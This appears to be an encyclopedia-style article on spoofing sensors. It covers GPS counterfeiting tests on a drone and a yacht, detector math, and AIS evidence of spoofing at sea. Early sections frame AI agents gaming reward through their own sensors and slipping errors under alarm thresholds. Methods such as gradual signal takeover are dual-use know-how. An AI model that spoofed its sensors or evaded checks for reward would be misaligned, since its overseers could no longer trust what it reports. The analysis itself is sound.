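# Spoofing of Sensors in Deployed Physical Systems

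## How a sensor reading can be false

Sensor spoofing means deliberately making a sensor system produce a plausible false value. Counterfeit satellite signals can shift a ship's displayed position by miles, laser pulses can make a self-driving car detect objects that aren't there, and an operator who dislikes what an instrument would show can interfere with it directly. Engineers have studied spoofing mainly as a security problem between an attacker and the sensor's owner.

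Programs trained by trial and error in simulated worlds have often found bugs in the simulator and exploited them for reward instead of doing the task. An agent working in the physical world is rewarded or graded based on sensor readings. Whether it would find similar flaws there depends largely on how hard the readings are to falsify, and for whom.

### From the world to the record

The true state is how the world is, for example where a ship actually lies. The reading is the value that a sensor system reports about it. Between them runs the measurement chain. The official vocabulary of measurement science has a similar term, and its entry, JCGM's *measuring chain*, defines it as the path of a signal "from a sensor to an output element". For deception that starts too late, because a false value can enter before the sensor does anything. Five stages cover the ground:

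1. The thing measured and its surroundings. An open flame next to a thermometer raises the reading while the weather stays as it was, an example from Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*.
2. The signal that carries information to the sensor. A transmitter that overpowers the satellites with counterfeit GPS signals makes a ship's receiver compute a wrong position, the kind of interference that Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, tracked across world shipping.
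3. The sensor. Ultrasound or a modulated laser beam can make a microphone record a command that nobody spoke, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor weaknesses, explain.
4. The processing. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make image-recognition software err, can cause a wrong label on a picture that the camera took correctly.
5. The stored or transmitted record. A crew can broadcast a false position over AIS, the radio system by which ships announce their identity and whereabouts, while the GPS receiver on board computes the right one.

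Cryptography protects a reading well while it is being transmitted, but hardly protects the earlier stages. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that it has mostly solved secure communication between digital devices, but that nothing can authenticate the measurement itself. A digital signature on a temperature record shows which thermometer sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether someone held a flame to the thermometer. Protection of the signal that reaches the sensor varies. Military GPS signals are unpredictable by design and so resist counterfeiting, but Bhatti and Humphreys write in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil ones are unencrypted, unauthenticated and specified in public documents.

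The sensor stage is the least intuitive. Designers intend a microphone to turn sound between 20 Hz and 20 kHz into a voltage, but its parts also respond to sounds outside that range and to things other than sound. An ideal microphone's output would be proportional to its input x. Xiao and colleagues write the output of a real component as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, and when x is the sum of two high tones, the squared term produces a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. Two inaudible ultrasounds may therefore leave an audible sound in the recording. Laser light can also affect a microphone. It warms part of the microphone, the warmth makes that part move, and the movement produces a voltage much as a voice would.

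Xiao and colleagues map the possibilities in a seven-by-seven grid of conversions between forms of energy. A sensor is vulnerable wherever a path through the grid starts from a signal that an attacker can send and ends in an electrical one. There are many possible paths, and in this respect a sensor does resemble a buggy simulator, because it has behavior that nobody designed. But a possible path does not guarantee a working attack. In 2019 Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted that researchers had openly carried out such injections only in laboratories. Xiao and colleagues grade the known attacks by range, cost and how much the attacker must know beforehand, because some researchers doubt that the attacks work well outside the lab.

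### Spoofing, jamming, faults and tampering

A spoofed sensor still appears to work. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the sensor gives no reading or an obviously bad one. Raymaker and colleagues note that in ship-tracking data, jamming leaves gaps, while spoofing leaves coherent false tracks. A fault is an unintended error, such as a loose cable or a software bug.

Tampering means interfering with the equipment itself rather than sending signals at it from outside. Because tampering is a method and spoofing and jamming are results, a single act can be both tampering and spoofing. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes an attack that requires both tampering and an outside signal. An adversary hides malicious circuitry in a sensor before installation, and the circuit stays inactive until a crafted physical signal triggers it. The circuit can then permanently disable the sensor or make it report false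 values.

Researchers have not settled on a term for attacks on sensor hardware. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen list half a dozen competing terms and avoid "spoofing", partly because it already has other meanings in work on authentication.

Cases of spoofing also differ in whom they deceive and in who has access to the chain. In external spoofing, an outsider deceives the party that relies on the reading, such as a ship's crew. In self-spoofing, a party falsifies the reading by which others judge it. Raymaker and colleagues use "self-spoofing" for ships that falsify their own AIS messages, and give the example of the Hyperion, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil. Its AIS record showed clusters of inland positions near Vladivostok, while other ships in the same corridor showed nothing odd. The likely targets were regulators and commodity trackers who follow ships by satellite, since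 the crew presumably knew their own position and anyone in the port could see the ship.

Xiao and colleagues report that studies of sensor attacks usually assume the attacker has no physical access to the victim's sensors and must infer success from indirect signs, such as an indicator light. A self-spoofer often owns the sensor, as carmakers that cheated on emissions tests owned the engines and the software, and can rehearse at leisure and check each result. An agent rewarded through its own sensors would be closer to the carmakers' position than to an outside attacker's. Since most published attack results assume an outside attacker, they may understate what such an agent could do.

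### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

These definitions depend on intent, but a reading shows little about intent, as one well-documented accident illustrates. On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

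The cable to the GPS antenna had come loose about 52 minutes out of port. In a *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise industry, the NTSB listed possible causes, such as crew members tripping over the cable or damaging it during maintenance, but did not identify which was responsible. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as its maker had intended. It estimated the ship's position from the last known position, compass heading and speed. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or current. Wind and sea from the east-northeast carried the ship off its track by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour for more than thirty hours.

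Several warnings could have revealed this. The receiver chirped for about a second, showed two small abbreviations on its screen and began to mark its output as invalid. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, the installer had not connected its external alarm, and the autopilot's software did not check for the invalid mark.

The autopilot ran its own check, which an earlier NTSB *Safety Recommendation* (1995) describes. It compared its dead-reckoned position with the position from the GPS receiver and would sound a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 meters apart. Once the cable had failed, the autopilot and the GPS receiver both calculated position from the same compass and speed data, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted away from both. A second receiver on the bridge, which used the land-based Loran-C radio-navigation system,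 showed the correct position when the officers looked at it after the grounding, but the autopilot could take its position from only one receiver at a time.

The crew's own checks also failed. The chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a shoal about 17 miles west of the lanes. The officer who relieved him did not see the next buoy when he should have, but when the captain asked, he said he had seen it.

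By the definitions above this was a fault, since nobody set out to give the ship a false position. But the result was what a spoofer would want, a wrong position that stayed believable all the way to the shoal. Losing the signal should have caused an obvious failure, but the receiver filled the gap with an estimate, and the processing stage turned a missing reading into a plausible false one. A jammer who drowned out the satellites at the same moment would have produced much the same track. Plausibility alone therefore can't distinguish spoofing from a fault, because the difference is one of purpose, which the data don't show. Raymaker and colleagues face this problem in shipping records. When one ship reports impossible movements and no other ship shares them, their method labels it "self-spoofed or faulty", and only further details, such as a change of name or flag under the same identity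 number, help identify the cause.

### A working thermometer in the wrong air

A sensor can also give a misleading reading while working correctly. On April 15, 2026, the weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a sudden rise in temperature. A trader on the betting site Polymarket who had bet $119 on a warm day made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. The French weather service inspected the station and then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Investigators had not established what happened, though users of online forums speculated that someone had heated the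 sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

Suppose the hairdryer guess is right. The thermometer then reported, correctly, the temperature of the air touching it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen would not class this as an attack on the sensor, because it changes the measured quantity and leaves the measurement alone. Whether the reading was false depends on what it was supposed to be a reading of. Measurement science has a word for that, the measurand, and *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* gives its current definition as the "quantity intended to be measured". The intended quantity was the air temperature at the airport, and a small pocket of heated air is something else. So the reading was false about its measurand, and producing it on purpose would be spoofing at the first stage of the chain. (It would also sit awkwardly between external spoofing and self-spoofing.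 A bettor has a stake in the reading, like a party under judgment, but no more right of access than a passer-by.)

The hairdryer is an easy case because everyone knows what an airport thermometer is for. Cases are harder to judge when nobody has written down which conditions a reading should represent. If someone aims a heater at a room thermostat and leaves the rest of the room cold, the thermostat still correctly measures the air around it. Whether that counts as cheating depends on whether the instruction was to warm the room or to bring the thermostat to 20 degrees. People who write instructions often want the room warmed but specify only the thermostat reading.

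### Why a deceiver differs from a fault

After the Royal Majesty grounding, the makers of bridge systems changed them to show a loss of satellite signals more clearly, and a second GPS unit became standard. These changes help against faults such as a loose cable, but Bhatti and Humphreys, who used counterfeit signals to take control of a 65-meter yacht's course, explain why they would do little against deliberate spoofing. The signals never disappear, so there is no loss to display. The counterfeit signals affect both the main and the backup receiver. If the false position shifts slowly enough, the difference between it and dead reckoning looks like the effect of an ocean current.

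If each of two receivers fails on one voyage in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on the same voyage about once in a million. Both show the same wrong position even less often. If the failures are not independent, the second receiver may add no protection. On the Royal Majesty, independence was lost by accident because the same compass and speed log fed both sides of the comparison. A spoofer can remove independence by sending one signal to both antennas.

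A deceiver can also exploit alarm limits. A typical check computes a residual, the difference between the reading and the value predicted from a model or from other sensors, and raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a limit τ. Nothing keeps an error from a broken part below τ, but a deceiver who knows or guesses the limit can keep every residual just under it. If the crew then restarts the prediction from the latest reading, as navigators do when they reset dead reckoning to a new position fix, the errors can add up to nearly nτ over n checks. With a limit of 200 meters and a reset every hour, the position error can reach almost 4.8 km in a day without an alarm.

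Bhatti and Humphreys treat deception as a special kind of fault, one that a strategic attacker partly controls. Their detector therefore minimizes the risk, under the worst of a set of reasonable attacks, that the ship strays beyond its safety limits before any alarm. A designer guarding against ordinary faults can reasonably plan for the average over those likely to occur, but an average over attacks would be of little use because the attacker chooses which one to run.

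Spoofing is by definition deliberate, but these checks can fail without any intent to deceive. They fail when something has selected an error for its ability to pass them. A human deceiver does this by planning, and a process that tries many actions and keeps those that produce good readings does it too. A safeguard that assumes independent errors is no better suited to such a process than to a spoofer.

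## Counterfeit GPS signals: the tests on a yacht and a drone

Between 2012 and 2014, a group at the University of Texas at Austin led by the engineer Todd Humphreys broadcast counterfeit GPS signals at a small helicopter drone and, with the owner's consent, at a large private yacht. Both vehicles moved in response to the false signals. The group also calculated how often a sensible automatic check would miss such an attack on a ship.

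### How a receiver computes its position

A GPS receiver works out where it is from the time that radio signals take to arrive from satellites. Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with data about its orbit and clock. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming one, which gives the moment of arrival. The travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes that distance by about 300 meters.

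The satellites carry atomic clocks, but an ordinary receiver does not, and its clock error shifts all the distances by the same amount. If the receiver is at position x and its clock runs b seconds ahead, the apparent distance to satellite i, whose position sᵢ is known, is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

Four satellites are enough to solve for the four unknowns, which are the three coordinates of x and the clock error b. With a fifth, the receiver can check the result. It finds the position that best fits all five distances and computes the residuals, the amounts by which each distance is off. If one satellite's clock is wrong, the five distances won't meet at a point.

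*GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, a survey of attacks and defenses by Psiaki and Humphreys, calls this check a rudimentary defense against spoofing (GNSS is the general name for satellite positioning systems). It exposes a forger whose signals are inconsistent with one another. But a competent forger picks a false position x′ and a false clock error b′, and computes every false distance from the same formula: ρᵢ′ = |x′ − sᵢ| + cb′. The false distances then all fit x′, no matter how many satellites the receiver uses, and the residuals are as small as they would be for genuine signals. The check relies on the signals being independent, but here too they all come from a single transmitter.

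### Why civil signals can be forged

Humphreys said in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* that genuine GPS signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a small amplifier can overpower them. Civil signals also have a public specification and no authentication. Bhatti and Humphreys add that the data these signals carry are highly predictable, so a forger can prepare most of the message before the satellite sends it.

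Even encrypted signals can be spoofed, as Psiaki and Humphreys note. A forger without the key to the military code can't generate it, but can record the whole signal from the sky and rebroadcast it more strongly. A receiver that locks on to the rebroadcast computes the position of the recording antenna instead of its own, and a time slightly behind the true one.

The forger still has to get the receiver to switch from the true signals to the false ones. One way is to jam the receiver until it loses the satellites, then transmit stronger counterfeits when it searches for them again. This works, but the interruption warns anyone who is watching. Gradual takeover avoids the interruption because the receiver never loses its lock. The false signals begin as near-perfect copies, aligned with the true ones at the victim's antenna and too weak to affect the receiver. The forger raises their strength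 until the receiver tracks them instead. The reported position doesn't move during this step, because the true and false signals still coincide. The forger then shifts each false signal away from the true one by the amount that the chosen false position requires.

To do this smoothly, the forger must receive the true signals too and know where the victim's antenna is to within a few meters.

### The drone at White Sands

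In June 2012 the group tried this at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as the university's Hornet Mini, a helicopter about five feet long and ten pounds in weight, typical of the drones police forces used. The drone hovered automatically about 60 feet above a sandy basin, and the transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 meters away.

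The counterfeit signals captured the drone's receiver at once. They then made the drone appear to be drifting, and the autopilot flew it the other way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations the false drift was upward, so the drone dived. A safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account from the university's wireless research group, WNCG.

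The drone dived even though it measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the GPS altitude. Its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height a moment ahead, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter, so a false climb rate distorted the height estimate. The attack did not affect the altimeter, and comparing the altimeter readings with the GPS climb rate might have revealed the false signal. The software blended the two sources, which reduces small random errors in each but does not by itself reject a source that has become false.

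The attacker had only crude control of the drone. An autopilot normally keeps a drone in place by measuring its position error and correcting it. Once the position reading no longer depends on where the drone is, the autopilot can't correct for a gust of wind that carries it away. The attacker has to make those corrections instead, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within meters at every moment and estimating the path it is trying to fly and how its controls will react. Shepard and colleagues claim only short-term control, though in all three dimensions, and write that fine-grained control is difficult, while making a drone crash is not.

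Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues, in *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, say that the Texas team built a controller that adjusted the false signals to the drone's movements, but could not steer the drone smoothly or reliably with it. Bhatti and Humphreys, citing a 2014 journal paper by Kerns and colleagues on the drone work, add that an attack that reacts in this way is also harder to hide. The safety pilot was a necessary precaution. Bhatti's thesis defense slides, *Sensor Deception Detection and Radio-Frequency Emitter Localization* (2015), include a photograph of him with the wreckage of an autonomous helicopter after what the caption calls a "slightly less-controlled test".

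Conditions at White Sands favored the attacker. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the result as a takeover of Adaptive Flight's "unprotected" drone "in ideal conditions". But drones other than this helicopter were also difficult to steer. A decade later, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* found that popular commercial drones from DJI and Autel were still vulnerable in a controlled chamber, but that full control of their speed and direction still required careful manipulation of the signals in real time.

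Counterfeit GPS signals can change the time a receiver reports as well as its position. *Evaluation of Smart Grid and Civilian UAV Vulnerability to GPS Spoofing Attacks* reports that, at the same exercise, the team remotely controlled the clock of a receiver of the kind that supplies precise time to measuring devices on the power grid.

### The yacht in the Mediterranean

Andrew Schofield, captain of the superyacht White Rose of Drachs, heard Humphreys describe the drone test at a conference in Austin in March 2013. According to *How to Hack a Superyacht* in The Walrus, Schofield asked Humphreys afterwards if he would like to try it at sea. That June, Humphreys and two graduate students joined the yacht for its passage from Monaco to Rhodes.

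A ship is an easier target than a drone. It moves slowly in long straight lines between waypoints, and anyone with an ordinary marine radar can track it. It also has a captain or autopilot that steers it back to its planned track, and the attacker can exploit these corrections. Let e be the ship's true distance to one side of that track. The spoofer makes the receiver report e − m, where m is an offset that the spoofer chooses. The captain or autopilot steers until the reported distance is zero, at which point e = m and the ship is m meters off its track. If m grows slowly enough, the ship follows it closely, which gives the attacker the fine control that was missing with the drone, with little effort and no need to react to the ship's movements.

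Navigators also expect some difference between dead reckoning and GPS, which they attribute to current and wind. A false sideways drift of half a meter per second, or about one knot, looks like an ordinary current.

Bhatti and Humphreys ran the attack in three stages:

1. The false drift was 0.5 m/s, until the ship was 200 meters off its true track.
2. The drift then increased to 2 m/s, deliberately too fast to pass for a current, until the ship was 700 meters off.
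3. The drift stopped, and the ship continued on a line parallel to the one its crew meant to follow.

Throughout, the captain made corrections to keep the displayed position within 200 meters of the planned track. The display showed the ship on course, and no alarm sounded. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* reports that people on board could feel the ship turn, and that its wake had a pronounced curve while the electronic chart showed a straight line. How sharply the ship must turn depends on how fast it moves sideways. At the yacht's nominal speed of 15 knots, moving sideways at 0.5 m/s takes a heading change of less than 4 degrees, which is easy to overlook, while 2 m/s takes about 15 degrees.

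According to The Walrus, a later, subtler run in the Aegean deflected the yacht by only two degrees, with no visible bend in the wake, and left it a mile off course after twenty minutes. At 15 knots, though, a two-degree deflection would put the yacht only about 300 meters off course in that time, so either the run was longer or the mile is an exaggeration.

### The transmitter was on board

The spoofing equipment stood on the yacht's upper deck. One antenna toward the stern received the true signals, and another broadcast the counterfeits toward the yacht's GPS antennas above the bridge. The spoofer therefore stayed a short, fixed distance from its target and could continuously compute the yacht's true position from the genuine signals. An attacker on another vessel would not automatically have these advantages.

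Humphreys told Inside GNSS that the group put the device on the yacht for convenience and could have run the same attack "over the air from miles away", limited only by the curvature of the earth. He argued that radar would supply the ship's true position and velocity. This is plausible, and the drone test did work across 620 meters, but the group did not test a remote attack on the yacht. Lining up signals to within meters at the antenna of a distant, rolling ship is harder than doing so from its deck. Whatley writes in *UT researchers hack yacht's GPS system*, a student newspaper report, that the device had to be relatively close to its target.

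The yacht test is therefore better evidence of what someone on board can do than of what a pirate over the horizon can do. Some defenses use several antennas to detect where signals come from, and an attacker could defeat them by aiming a separate transmitter at each antenna. In their survey, Psiaki and Humphreys say this would probably be practical only with a "cooperative victim", such as a fishing crew that spoofs its own tracking device in order to poach. The crew would have much the same access as the researchers had on the yacht.

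### A check for slow drift

Bhatti and Humphreys later tested their detector on data logged during the attack. The detector uses only the compass, the GPS receiver and the speed log, which measures speed through the water. It is a residual test with a limit derived from a model of how currents behave.

At regular intervals the detector predicts where the ship should be, from its heading, its speed and the latest estimate of the current. It subtracts the prediction from the GPS position, which leaves a residual with a north part r₁ and an east part r₂. An error of 100 meters might be routine or alarming, depending on how uncertain the prediction was, so the detector squares the residual and scales it by the expected error σ:

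q = (r₁² + r₂²) / σ²

The alarm sounds if q exceeds a threshold λ. When nothing is wrong, the chance of this in any one check is e^(−λ/2), so the designer can set λ from the number of false alarms the crew will tolerate. With a check every 250 seconds and one false alarm a month, the chance per check has to be about 1 in 10,000, which puts λ at about 18.5. The residual then has to be a little over four times its expected size to set off the alarm.

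A rough calculation shows why a slow attack gets through. In the paper's example model, unpredictable currents typically run at about 0.2 m/s and change over a few minutes, so after 250 seconds the predicted position is uncertain by roughly 40 meters in each direction. A false drift of 0.5 m/s shifts the GPS position by 125 meters in the same time, about three times the expected error, which gives a q of around 10. This is suspicious but well below the alarm threshold λ of 18.5. If the crew accepted a false alarm every day instead of every month, λ would fall to about 12, and a check would catch the drift roughly half the time. However, with about thirty false alarms a month, the crew might learn to ignore the alarm.

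The interval between checks matters as much as the threshold. When checks are very frequent, the false position barely moves between them and no single residual looks odd, while very rare checks let the whole attack happen between two of them. Bhatti and Humphreys searched for the interval that minimizes the risk under the worst attack in a plausible range. For a ship that must stay within 200 meters of its track, as in a harbor approach, and for false drifts of 0.5 to 2 m/s, the best interval was about 250 seconds.

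Even then, the worst attack had a probability of about 0.90 of carrying the ship past the 200-meter limit undetected. This figure assumes that an attack occurs and is averaged over its possible starting times. The probability is high because at 0.5 m/s the ship reaches the limit in 400 seconds, which allows only one or two checks, and each will probably miss the attack. A faster attack moves the position more between checks but may be over before the first one.

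With more room the detector does much better. Bhatti and Humphreys worked through a second scenario, with slower drifts, and the results from the two are best read side by side:

| Allowed distance off track | False drifts considered | Risk that the worst attack passes unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 m | 0.5 to 2 m/s | about 0.90 |
| 400 m or less | 0.1 to 1 m/s | above 0.9 |
| 3 km | 0.1 to 1 m/s | about 0.67 |
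| 7 km or more | 0.1 to 1 m/s | near zero |

A steady false drift becomes distinguishable from real currents over several hours because it grows in proportion to time. The uncertainty from currents grows only roughly with the square root of time, since currents vary and their effects partly cancel. For the 3-kilometer limit, the best interval between checks was about 100 minutes, and even the fastest drift considered needs almost two hours to carry a ship 7 kilometers. The detector is therefore useful in the open ocean but close to useless in a channel, where a drift of a few hundred meters can put a ship aground.

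The detector ran five times on the data logged during the yacht attack, with the checks starting at different moments. None of the five runs detected the slow stage before the ship was more than 200 meters off course. Four of the five caught the fast stage before the ship was 700 meters off course. One miss in five is higher than the calculated risk of under 1%, but that calculation assumed a steady 2 m/s attack with a 700-meter limit, and the real attack changed speed partway. The fast stage also lasted only about 250 seconds, the length of a single interval between checks.

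A more sophisticated detection statistic would be of limited help. A filter tuned to the exact shape of one attack would detect that attack better but do worse against attacks of a different shape. Bhatti and Humphreys looked for a pair of strategies, one for the attacker and one for the defender, that neither side would gain by changing, but did not find one. They instead used a test that makes no assumption about the path of the false position. They also doubt that any detector using only GPS and a ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably catch a subtle attack in time.

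### A second voyage

Schofield hosted the group again in June 2014, this time with a team from Cornell University that was trying to detect the attacks as they happened. The Cornell detector examined the signals themselves rather than the ship's motion. True signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while the counterfeits all came from one transmitter. Two antennas a hand's width apart can be used to distinguish them, because the phase difference between the antennas depends on the direction a signal comes from. That difference varies among genuine signals but is the same for all signals from a single source.

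In the most dramatic test, counterfeit signals moved the yacht's reported position from the Adriatic to the coast of Libya in 50 minutes. The false route ran in a straight line through the earth, more than 23 kilometers below the surface at its deepest, at speeds above 900 knots. At one point the GPS display on the bridge read 621 knots, though the yacht could reach only about 15. No crew would have believed this, but the receiver kept reporting positions no ship could occupy, and the electronic chart kept plotting them. The Cornell detector flagged the attack within half a second, before the false position had begun to move.

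Psiaki and colleagues report that in another test, the attack failed to capture the ship's receiver even though the false signals were much stronger than the true ones at the detector's antennas. They guess that the ship's antenna was less sensitive in the transmitter's direction. In a further test, the attackers counterfeited the signals of only four of the nine satellites in view. The detector missed this attack because it assumed that either all the signals were false or none were, and the ship's receiver reported a false altitude.

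In 2012, before the failed capture, Shepard and colleagues wrote that their attack had always succeeded against a wide variety of civil receivers. On a real ship, success depended on where the transmitter stood and how strong its signals were, and the teams spent part of the 2014 voyage adjusting both.

### Invited access, few trials and a helpful crew

The yacht's captain and owner had agreed to the test and invited the researchers, who could set up on deck. During the 2014 tests, colleagues on the bridge could tell them by walkie-talkie how each attack was going, which a hostile attacker would have to guess.

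The crew knew that a test was under way, and according to The Walrus, Schofield himself gave the order to begin. Psiaki and colleagues write that the crew remained unaware of the yacht's true course, which is right about what the instruments showed them. But their task was to keep the displayed position on the planned line, and nobody had asked them to look for deception, for example by comparing the chart with the radar. A crew on an ordinary voyage would not be expecting an attack, but would have more reason to investigate a turn they could feel. The test shows that the bridge equipment raised no alarm, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a watchful officer would notice the deception.

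There were also few trials. The analysis of the 2013 attack rests on one logged run of one ship in open water, and the published accounts describe individual attempts without giving an attack success rate. The yacht's speed log wasn't working, so the authors assumed a constant 15 knots based on the throttle setting. Their risk figures come from the model, and the simulations that agreed with them used the same model of currents.

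The attacks initially took considerable effort. One of the students told Whatley in 2013 that five PhD students had spent about five years developing the device to that point, and that it was out of reach for most terrorist organizations. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues had estimated that more than a hundred university researchers around the world could each build one from scratch with a year of dedicated work. Both estimates now overstate the effort an attacker needs. In June 2015 someone posted working software for generating false GPS signals on a public website, and Psiaki and Humphreys put the cost of a basic spoofing capability at under $5,000.

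## GPS spoofing of ships, aircraft and drones outside experiments

Since the yacht tests, GPS spoofing has become routine around war zones. Most of it comes from military transmitters meant to confuse drones and missiles, but passing ships and airliners receive the same signals. Ships and aircraft broadcast the positions their receivers compute, so researchers can estimate the extent of spoofing by searching those broadcasts for physically impossible movements.

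### Impossible movements in ship tracks

International rules require AIS on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. The AIS transmitter takes its position from the GPS receiver, so a ship whose GPS is spoofed broadcasts a false position. Raymaker and colleagues searched the AIS tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025, using a worldwide feed from the satellite company Spire Global.

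They first examined each ship separately. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, kept a running estimate of the ship's position and velocity. It assumed constant speed and heading between reports:

predicted position = last estimated position + velocity × elapsed time

A container ship at 20 knots covers only about 600 meters in a minute, so a large distance between its predicted and reported positions is hard to explain by the ship's movement. The software flagged a report if that distance exceeded 5 km, the implied speed exceeded 60 knots, or the reported position was on land. Stray errors are common in AIS data, so an episode counted only if at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were flagged.

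They then compared ships with one another, because a spoofer on the coast affects every receiver in range. For each episode, the software drew a line from the ship's last credible position before the episode to its first credible position after it. The software then grouped points where lines from different ships crossed if those points were less than 50 km apart, roughly the distance over which a ground transmitter can reach a ship before the horizon blocks the signal. It excluded ships whose errors matched no other ship's as faulty or self-spoofed.

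The first step flagged 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of the total, in nearly 18,000 episodes with a median length of 40 minutes. The second step produced 31 zones, which Raymaker and colleagues graded by the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | Zones | Where | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corroborated | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asian seas | Distinctive pattern plus outside reports |
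| Newly identified | 9 | Baltic and North Sea, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | Distinctive pattern only |
| Suggestive | 9 | Rivers in China and Russia, Atlantic and Adriatic | Shared errors with a less distinctive pattern |

The 22 zones with strong evidence of spoofing are those in the top two grades. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, a pattern earlier investigators had documented there. The outside support is less direct for other zones, such as Hormuz, where it consists of earlier Iranian interference and the mass disruption a year later. The researchers also assigned the grades themselves and knew which zone they were grading.

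The evidence for the new zones is the shape and timing of the false tracks. On December 31, 2024, almost 200 vessels in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump north, south, east and west at the same time, some by thousands of kilometers. The US government's public AIS data contain the same jumps, so a processing error at Spire is unlikely. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that a naval or coast guard test caused the jumps, but no outside report confirms this.

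Two checks support the method. In 22 of the world's busiest ports with no reported spoofing, it typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels. The ships in a typical zone sailed under 30 different flags, so they are unlikely to have all agreed to falsify their positions.

### What the ship data leave out

The method misses false positions less than 5 km from the prediction, episodes shorter than half an hour, windows in which under 70% of the reports look wrong, and anything that affects a single ship. Raymaker and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound. The method would not have detected the 2013 attack on the White Rose of Drachs, which involved a single yacht and a deviation of a few hundred meters.

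The 0.7% figure is less reliable as a count of spoofed ships because it includes some vessels with faulty transmitters or with identity numbers that several ships share. Counting only the corroborated zones leaves a little over 1,000 vessels. The count also depends heavily on how strict the rule is. At its peak, the Gulf of Mexico zone contained 13 vessels under the 70% rule, but 1,196 if a single impossible report was enough to include a vessel.

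AIS data contain the position a receiver computed but no information about the signal that produced it. The data can't be used to locate a transmitter or identify its operator, so Raymaker and colleagues infer every cause in their study from place, timing and pattern. Off Gaza, for example, dozens of ships appeared to jump to Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan, and the jumps peaked when the fighting did. No navigator would accept an airport as the ship's position, so the ships were probably not the intended targets. The researchers infer that the ships received signals meant for air defense.

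In August 2024 Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea that Russian forces had used for spoofing, and spoofing in the area fell markedly, according to *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) by OpsGroup, an organization of pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers. The rig can't have been the only source, since the Black Sea was still the most heavily affected region in the ship data that winter.

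### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea and stayed there for more than five weeks. The grounding cost millions of dollars. Before it happened, the ship's AIS track had jumped from the true route onto a straight line with a constant bearing.

Raymaker and colleagues found the same kind of track in their data from four months earlier. On January 21 the bulk carrier Charmous appeared to jump onto a straight line near Port Sudan, and at least 11 other vessels within 50 km did the same at overlapping times. These false tracks had the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's to the fifth decimal place of a degree, which is about one meter on the ground.

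The match is good evidence that one source was active on both occasions, because unrelated faults would be unlikely to agree so closely. Someone monitoring the tracks could have warned ships about the area months before the accident. The match is weaker evidence about why the ship ran aground. Raymaker and colleagues cite shipping-trade reports that blamed spoofing, not an official investigation like the one into the Royal Majesty. The track shows what the receiver computed, but not what the officers looked at or how they reacted to the jump. If spoofing was the cause, a sudden jump in position that a careful watch might have noticed was enough to put a large ship aground.

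### False positions passed from ship to ship in the Strait of Hormuz

In early 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, GPS interference spread across the Persian Gulf. The maritime data firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected vessels in 24 hours, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. Ships falsely appeared to be at airports, at inland sites and on top of a nuclear power plant. The count includes jamming as well as spoofing, so it isn't a count of spoofed ships.

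Crews mostly recognized that their displays were wrong. Todd Humphreys, who led the yacht tests, says in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a seasoned crew knows its equipment is compromised when the display shows the ship circling on land. The crew can then navigate by radar, binoculars and the shape of the coast.

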